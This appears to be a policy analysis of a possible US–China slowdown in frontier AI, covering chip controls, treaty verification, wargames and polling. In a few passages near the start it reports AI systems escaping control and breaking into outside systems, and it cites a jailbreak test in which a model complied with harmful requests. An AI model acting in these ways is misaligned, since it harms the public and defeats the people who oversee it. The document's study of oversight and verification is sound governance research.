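Amodei answers that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". On this view, an uncontrolled system is equally bad wherever it comes from, but more likely to come from China. There is some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests under a well-known jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

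The DeepSeek result measures how easily a user can misuse a model, not how likely the model is to escape control. The worst known loss-of-control incident came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. American companies may look worse here because they disclose more, but after the summer of 2026 "carefully preventing" is too generous a description of their record.

People who agree on all this can still disagree about which risks to accept. Suppose someone thinks China leading in AI would be half as bad as a catastrophe. They should accept a slowdown that cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points as long as it raises the chance of China leading by less than 20 points. An American pause with no end date might well fail that test, but a mutual pause would pass easily if it held and kept the gap between the two countries constant.

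The other reply is that whoever controls the most powerful AI will be dangerous, whatever their country. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few technology companies will control most resources and leave everyone else with weak AI. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent this, and wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone. That would spread power more widely, but also give criminals and terrorists the most dangerous models.

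American critics have similar worries about the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Katzke and Futerman have a more extreme worry, that whoever controlled an American superintelligence might use it to stage a coup.

Defenders of American leadership can answer that the United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, and that China does not. This difference is probably the best reason to prefer an American lead. But Anthropic's point about human enforcers also applies to the United States. An American president who could replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI would depend less on people who might refuse an illegal order. So the argument supports an American lead only as long as elections, courts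 and the press can still constrain the people who control the AI.

### Amodei's plan to spend the lead on safety

Calls for a slowdown grew quickly. The AI company employees' open letter had more than 1,100 signatures in July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. On 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei published his essay four days later. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, responded favourably.

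Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

In Bauschard's summary, Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He is in effect saying that American companies can use the months they are ahead to work on safety.

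The US lead over China looks too short for a slowdown of a year or two. An eight-month lead would not cover it, and a three-month lead would barely allow time to test one model. Amodei therefore also wants the US government to stop sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them, as Stan reports, and to act against smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad. Anthropic estimated in May that stronger controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be enough, but it would take time to build, so the first months of any slowdown would use up some of the present lead.

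Gan's model suggests that secrecy could help as much as chip controls. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, extends it to 13.5. The two changes may not be equally hard to achieve, and the model leaves out their cost. If the leader used the extra time from better secrecy to pause longer, the simulated risk of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%.

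In the same model, a ceiling on monthly risk slows the leader most when its AI is most powerful. The risk from the leader's own AI falls from 75% to 65%, but the global risk rises from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage and does not slow down. The law that Amodei (2026) outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which might have a similar effect if they bound only American companies. Critics of unilateral restraint therefore have a strong case here, even when the restraint is well short of a pause.

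Leavy calls Amodei's plan self-sabotage. He argues that a country can win the AI race by owning the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both. He has a good case on open models, since a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. On superintelligence, he is right only if the slowdown sets the United States back by more than its lead, which Amodei's limit is supposed to prevent.

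Chinese critics also accuse Amodei of acting for commercial reasons, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check its figures against other sources, such as CAISI's figure of eight months, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

More seriously, the parts of the plan work against each other. Chip controls give American companies more time to slow down, but they make Beijing less likely to join, as its angry response to the essay suggested. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Leicht and Singer are more hopeful, because they think China's refusal probably reflects the current rivalry and may change once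 its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. If so, American companies would be gaining time for Chinese opinion to shift as well as for safety research.

If Chinese opinion did not shift, the time available for a slowdown would eventually run out. In November Amodei repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Those two commitments would conflict if Chinese labs caught up while American models were still unsafe.

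## Whether compliance could be checked

Many critics think neither side in a mutual slowdown could tell whether the other was complying. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. The R Street Institute argues that AI has no measurable equivalent of a warship's tonnage and that permitted research looks the same as forbidden research. Thorough inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets.

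The critics are right that a model's size doesn't reveal its abilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead limits compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can in principle count. Compute is a crude measure of capability, but naval treaties relied on a similarly crude measure when they used tonnage to limit the fighting power of warships.

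Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what the large clusters are running and what researchers are working on. The R Street Institute's point about research is strong for researchers but weak for chips, which are physical objects that use a lot of electricity.

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would need none. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The limit on clusters supports the limits on training, because an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

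### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site and register its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could compare the proposed register with existing sales records, because few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

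Sales records would miss chips that left the legal market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Washington would also depend on Beijing for records of chips that Chinese factories made for Chinese buyers. This dependence matters little while China makes so few chips, but it would matter more as Chinese production grew.

Satellites can detect large data centres without relying on anyone's honesty. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting the cooling. A data centre that large has visible substations and transmission lines, and gives off detectable heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

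Governments already have these satellites and can use them without the other side's consent, so satellite monitoring is the most mature of the checks. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing, and they do not always distinguish a data centre from another heavy user of electricity. The draft therefore suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter. More efficient chips would also make a site with a given amount of computing power easier to hide, which is one reason the draft bans research into them.

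### What a data centre is running

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the techniques of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than serving customers did, so a cluster with slow cables could serve customers but not train a new model.

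The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear sites. The equivalent for AI is much less developed. Scher and colleagues call research on it "nascent", and they put joint American and Chinese tests in the third of six stages that run from before their treaty to after it. As a fallback, they propose switching off any chips that inspectors cannot verify and having someone confirm that the chips stay off. Inspectors could do that today, but it would be expensive because the same chips serve paying customers.

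The newest proposals focus on record-keeping. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each AI company log every job its chips perform, including how long it took, who ran it and which model it involved. An independent auditor would verify the log, and the company would publish the share of its compute that went to each purpose. In their hypothetical example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it.

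Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even under a binding limit. This figure comes from their analysis of possible loopholes, and a trial might find a larger error. They also designed the scheme for companies, whereas an international inspector might face a company backed by its government.

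Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the agreement. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company with a million H100s could misreport the use of 60,000. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. An error of that size would do little harm to a rule that cut research from two-thirds of compute to a fifth, but it could conceal a serious breach of a pause. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean treat the scheme as a stopgap. They estimate that a 15% cap on research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they argue that governments should use that year to set up something more durable.

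Auditors would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition but say the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no compute for safety research. American and Chinese auditors could honestly classify the same job differently, and each might suspect the other of cheating.

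Some of this reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This should show whether outsiders can understand a frontier company's records, but it will be a much weaker test of whether they could catch a company trying to deceive them.

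### What inspectors would learn

Under the draft treaty, a developer would have to disclose all its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in person. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but the treaty's technical body would have to give both governments everything it received.

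Two features of the draft treaty limit how much sensitive information inspections could expose. Training runs of this size could use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors should not find any new ones. The treaty would also ban the largest runs, so developers would have no new frontier models to reveal. They would still have their old models, however, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

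For military and intelligence sites, the draft treaty allows less physical access and more automated monitoring. This would make the treaty easier for generals to accept and addresses the trade-off between transparency and security that has defeated other arms agreements. But a government could most easily justify keeping inspectors out of these same sites, so the checks might be weakest where the other side was most suspicious.

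### Chips that report on themselves

Better hardware could reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. In a 2025 paper on tamper-resistant chip devices, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie describe a small "guarantee processor" that would sit beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor could certify what the chip had done or stop the chip from breaking a rule. An inspector who never saw the code or the data might then learn that a data centre had stayed within its limit.

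Neither China nor the United States would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards. The two countries could design the device together, with each side having to justify every choice. They could also fit it with two processors, one from each side, and have it lock if their results differ. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. This duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie think buyers could afford.

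The enclosure is probably the hardest part, because protecting hardware from physical tampering is a less established science than cryptography. The devices would also provide no information about chips without them, so inspectors would still need the register. Even one compromised device might let someone copy a powerful model out of the system, though secretly training a new model would require many compromised devices.

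All this is still at the design stage. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop hardware able to resist a capable state that feared the consequences of being caught. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. As of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress. A software update that made chips report their location could come sooner, but owners could decline to install it. It would be more useful against smugglers than against a determined government, which could probably defeat it.

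### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

A limit on compute does not stop researchers from finding ways to use it more efficiently. The draft treaty therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. An intelligence agency could follow that many people. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers using ordinary computers might escape notice.

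Whistleblowers are probably the best hope of catching such a group. A defector finally exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the draft treaty would offer informants protected channels for reporting and asylum for themselves and their families. Intelligence agencies already recruit informants, but nobody has set up the treaty's system. That system would probably work better in the United States than in China, where an informant would risk more and could not turn to a free press. This supports the critics' fear that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China.

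The draft's process for following up a tip is weaker than it looks, because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The treaty's executive council, whose initial members would be those two countries, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. If it did, the government concerned would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours, and its country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. A veto would arouse suspicion but wouldn't settle whether anyone had cheated.

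A newer problem with watching researchers is that AI systems now do some of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. By December 2026, Anthropic was publishing figures on how much of its AI research was done by AI. A data centre could run a permitted model on permitted chips and use it to invent better training methods. Inspectors would see no large training run and might find few people to interview. They would have to monitor what the model was working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the creation of a new model.

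### Falling compute needs

Counting chips is useful only while dangerous models need a lot of them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. These models included some that advanced the frontier. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

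This immediately weakens the case for the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that some regulators use. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴, a hundred times lower, so Anthropic's statement does not directly undermine it. The draft would have banned DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and was near the frontier in August 2025.

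The trend is a bigger threat to the treaty than the present level. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A later estimate, by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts the gain at about sixfold. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 11,700 H100s. Later developers could match the resulting model with far fewer:

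| Years from now | H100s needed if compute needs fall threefold a year | H100s needed if they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| 1 | 3,900 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 3 | 430 | 54 |
| 4 | 140 | 9 |

A secret project of this kind would therefore begin at about the smallest size that intelligence services could probably detect. Within two years it would need around 1,000 chips or fewer, and detection is doubtful at that size. At the faster rate, it would fall below the treaty's 16-chip limit by the fourth year. A developer could also match the model openly, because a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would be enough after 4.2 years at the slower rate or 2.6 years at the faster one, both within the five years that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

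Negotiators could keep lowering the limits, but not for long. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, maintaining the same protection after two years would mean monitoring clusters as small as two chips. Scher and colleagues recognise that inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, and think that doing so might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

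These projections probably exaggerate what would happen under a treaty that worked. They are based on years when thousands of researchers could experiment with a great deal of compute, and progress should slow if most of them stopped. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that don't show up in an average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to two ordinary years of progress.

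Matching today's models might also be less dangerous than building better ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that this depended on how much compute the most dangerous abilities required. Anthropic's disclosure covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods could reproduce it with a third of that.

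The draft treaty bans research into better algorithms, so it depends on watching researchers. Plan A would publish that research instead, which leaves inspectors less to look for but also gives every secret project the benefit. Publication is safe only while inspectors can see every cluster large enough to use the results. A third participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that Plan A underestimates how easy covert projects would be, and that its pause could not last as long as planned.

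### Measuring the model instead

Some researchers want to measure models more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, whether the improvement came from more chips or better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the testing group METR who thought this a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

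Perplexity has its own weaknesses. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, so it misses what a model learns in the second, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. In that second stage, reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Companies also divide text into pieces of different sizes. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that this makes a simple comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores misleading. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could game the measure by building a capable model that scores badly on it.

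Negotiators might solve some of these problems by agreeing on a common test. But inspectors could test only the models they knew about, so even with a perplexity limit they would still need to search for hidden chips.

### Which limits inspectors could check

| Limit | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of the most dangerous open-weight models | Now | Agreeing which models are too dangerous |
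| A freeze on new data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s | Now, mostly by satellite | Smaller sites |
| Switching off declared data centres | Now, with inspectors on site | The cost to customers and owners |
| A cap on training runs in declared data centres | A rough version now; a reliable one after development work | Telling training from other uses without exposing secrets |
| A cap on the share of compute that goes to research | After development work | Classifying jobs and catching false records |
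| A cap that also covers small hidden clusters | Not reliably | Falling compute needs |
| A ban on research into better algorithms | Not reliably | Small teams, and AI that does the research |
| A ban on any model above a certain ability | Not before training | Nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do |

Dodge and Hochberg's "almost impossible" therefore overstates the difficulty of checking limits on large data centres. It is close to the truth for a ban on algorithmic research, and a long pause needs something like that ban to keep its other limits meaningful. Checks can work without catching everyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a pause can hold if monitoring deters cheating and imposes a burden both countries will accept. Satellites, inspectors and informants might together deter cheating during a short pause on large training runs, but they are much less likely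 to do so during a pause of five years or more, unless progress in algorithms slows sharply.

Delay makes compliance harder to check. If tamper-resistant hardware takes two to five years to develop and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model as capable as today's will need only 1/9 to 1/243 as much compute by the time the hardware is ready. Engineers could start developing the hardware without a treaty, and Scher and colleagues list this among the steps governments can take now. Some of the hardware would also be useful to opponents of a treaty, because chips that reported their location would make the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg recommend easier to enforce.

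## What exercises and surveys add

Even if inspectors can verify a limit on AI, leaders must be willing to sign it and voters must be willing to let them. Researchers have studied leaders' choices mainly through tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials and talk through an invented crisis, while pollsters have surveyed voters. Very little of this work directly tests an agreement between the United States and China.

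### Players in an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a game about an AI race between states, chiefly the United States and China, and between developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that international agreements and challenges to their robustness were recurring themes. Players were often willing to make deals, which supports advocates of restraint, but the deals were fragile, which supports skeptics. The facilitators control how the technology advances and what goes wrong, so designers who fear a race may build a game in which racing ends badly.

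RAND, an American research organisation, runs a larger series called "Day After AGI". Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs in a year, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

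In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the scenario most relevant to restraint six times. Players advised the US president after learning from American intelligence that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for help.

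The players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about the danger. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with Beijing. The more strongly players believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, the more seriously they considered steps that could destabilise relations with China. The formal race models depend on the same two judgements, so the exercise is modest evidence that people facing these choices reason roughly as the models assume.

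Everyone in this exercise was on the American side. The players could recommend an entente, but no Chinese team was there to accept it, refuse it or cheat on it. The exercise is therefore evidence about whether Washington might offer an entente, but not about how Beijing would respond.

The game does add something on detection and response. American intelligence had already found the Chinese programme when play began, yet players still had to judge whether its 12-month timetable was believable. In a real pause, officials who discovered a secret project would also have to argue about how far along it was, which would take up some of the time they had to respond. Predd and colleagues also report that the players who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Gan's model of cheating allows for a slow restart, and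 these players evidently expected the usual procedures to be too slow.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run four times, in which a simulated committee of senior American officials faced a loss-of-control crisis. Comparing players before and after such a crisis could test the idea, which McGuire considers, that a disaster might push the two countries into serious talks. These two exercises can't provide that comparison because their scenarios differ in too many ways.

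Players in all these games risk nothing. They can propose an entente in a two-hour exercise without having to defend it to Congress or the armed forces, or propose sabotaging a Chinese data centre without having to live with the retaliation.

### What Americans say about slowing down

In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China.

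This caution predates the incidents of summer 2026. TIME reported that in a June 2024 poll of 1,040 voters, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing to be first.

Support for an actual pause depends heavily on the alternative a survey question offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports on a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts wanted "a temporary pause" on building AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulation was stronger. Two-thirds supported the idea, but the question offered no other way of making AI safer.

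AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about a ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved they would be safe. Voters chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but rejected it by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Much of the support for a pause may therefore reflect a preference for some regulation over none. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

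These results suggest that pacing is more politically feasible than a general pause, though superintelligence may be an exception. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building it at all. But the 82% were agreeing with a single statement presented without a counterargument, which is easier than choosing between two policies.

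### When the question mentions China

The clearest evidence that raising the threat from China changes people's answers comes from an undated survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, limits still had a clear lead, with 50% in favor and 33% wanting Americans to develop AI as fast as possible. The pollsters asked the same people before and after the warning, so some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the warning was for. The group also advises its readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions".

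Other pollsters have asked about the trade-off in a single question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll on careful and rapid development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a poll that made respondents choose between stricter rules and the American lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll that asked about falling behind after a question in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI might really destroy humanity.

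| Poll | What it offered | China's part in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | A temporary pause | None | 67% for, 16% against |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | Limits on rapid American development | None, then a possible world leader | 66% for limits, then 50% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development or a rapid advance | A rival to stay ahead of | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
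| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules or keeping the lead | A country that might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety standards shared with other countries | An adversary that carries on without restrictions, in the opponents' argument | 55% for, 26% against |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk | One of the countries that might get ahead | Split |

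None of these questions describes a limit that also slows China down. Pollsters ask voters about a pause without mentioning China, or about restraint that might let China win. The polls therefore confuse mutual with unilateral restraint, as supporters complain political speeches do, and this probably makes support for a mutual limit look lower than it is.

A better survey would randomly divide respondents into three groups. The first would hear that the United States would pause, the second that it would pause only if China did, and the third that inspectors would also check both countries. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much reciprocity matters to voters, and that between the second and third would measure how much inspections overcome distrust.

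Voters may also misjudge who would gain from a mutual limit. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, three times as many said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, although many were unsure. But in CAISI's tests, China was about eight months behind. Someone who believes China leads might think a freeze would lock in American inferiority, even if the officials negotiating it thought it would preserve an American lead. Only 43% told Pew that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

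### A treaty, and trust in Beijing

Americans are more divided over working with other countries on AI than over caution at home. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51% said the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49% said it should act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored independence.

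A month later, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found more support with a different question, which compared shared safety standards to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation and included the opponents' warning about China. Excluding the 19% who were unsure, 68% were in favour. Republicans supported the idea by 49% to 33%, so much of the partisan divide in the Fox poll may come from the phrase "act independently". Republican support matters because a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, which would require many Republican votes.

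But the institute's question is weak evidence of support for a deal with China. The supporters' argument in the question is about coordinating with allies, and the opponents' argument depends on China staying outside. In the same poll, 64% supported export controls on AI technology for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. A voter who wants common rules among allies and fewer chips for China could consistently give both answers.

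The public shares the critics' distrust of the Chinese Communist Party. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% did not trust the party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, with 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats saying so. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. The pollsters didn't describe any inspections or penalties, so these answers measure trust in the party's word rather than in a verified agreement.

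However, distrust did not turn most people against restraint. Since 66% of the sample initially wanted limits on American development and 74% distrusted China, at least 40% must have held both views. That minimum fell to 24% after the warning about Chinese leadership. These people would apparently accept some limits at home without expecting China to keep its side of a bargain. The question covered only policies that "limit rapid AI development", so their answers don't show support for anything as drastic as a pause.

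Voters know little about how Beijing would behave, so the 74% figure should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether China would cheat. It is better evidence that a president would struggle to win public support for a treaty that relied on trust, and that support might collapse quickly after the first report of a violation.

### Survey experiments and Chinese opinion

Experiments that give randomly chosen groups different information can separate the effect of an argument from the views people already had. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from 2018, in which researchers showed Americans one of several short messages about an AI arms race, then measured their support for investing in military AI and for cooperating with China. The messages did little to change people's preferences, except that a warning about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement that the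 United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Persuading people that a race is dangerous may therefore reduce their support for racing without increasing their support for a deal. The experiment did not describe a specific agreement, and it took place before ChatGPT was released.

The closest thing to a poll on an arms treaty is a survey of 1,202 adults that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran in July and August 2025. Majorities in both parties favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Such a ban would be much less restrictive than a cap on training, because it would cover one kind of weapon and leave the rest of the AI industry alone.

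Comparable surveys have included China, but they don't cover a slowdown. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, among people surveyed in seven countries, agreement that "AI requires regulation" was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents already live under AI rules that their government promotes, so their agreement may only mean that they approve of present policy. It doesn't show whether they would accept limits negotiated with Washington.

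*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is less encouraging for supporters of restraint. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, using six scenarios that varied in how lethal the AI was and how much control humans kept. Respondents did not categorically oppose military AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Perhaps people who find AI frightening want their own side to have it. If so, rising fear of AI would not necessarily lead the public to demand limits on both countries.

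Chinese opinion would also constrain Xi less than American opinion constrains a president. The views of Chinese officials, companies and scientists would be more useful, but there is little sound data on them. Finke proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about which risks worry them and which remedies they find most promising. He expects contradictory answers with no clear majority, but thinks the survey might find unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave an informal preview of such views at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.
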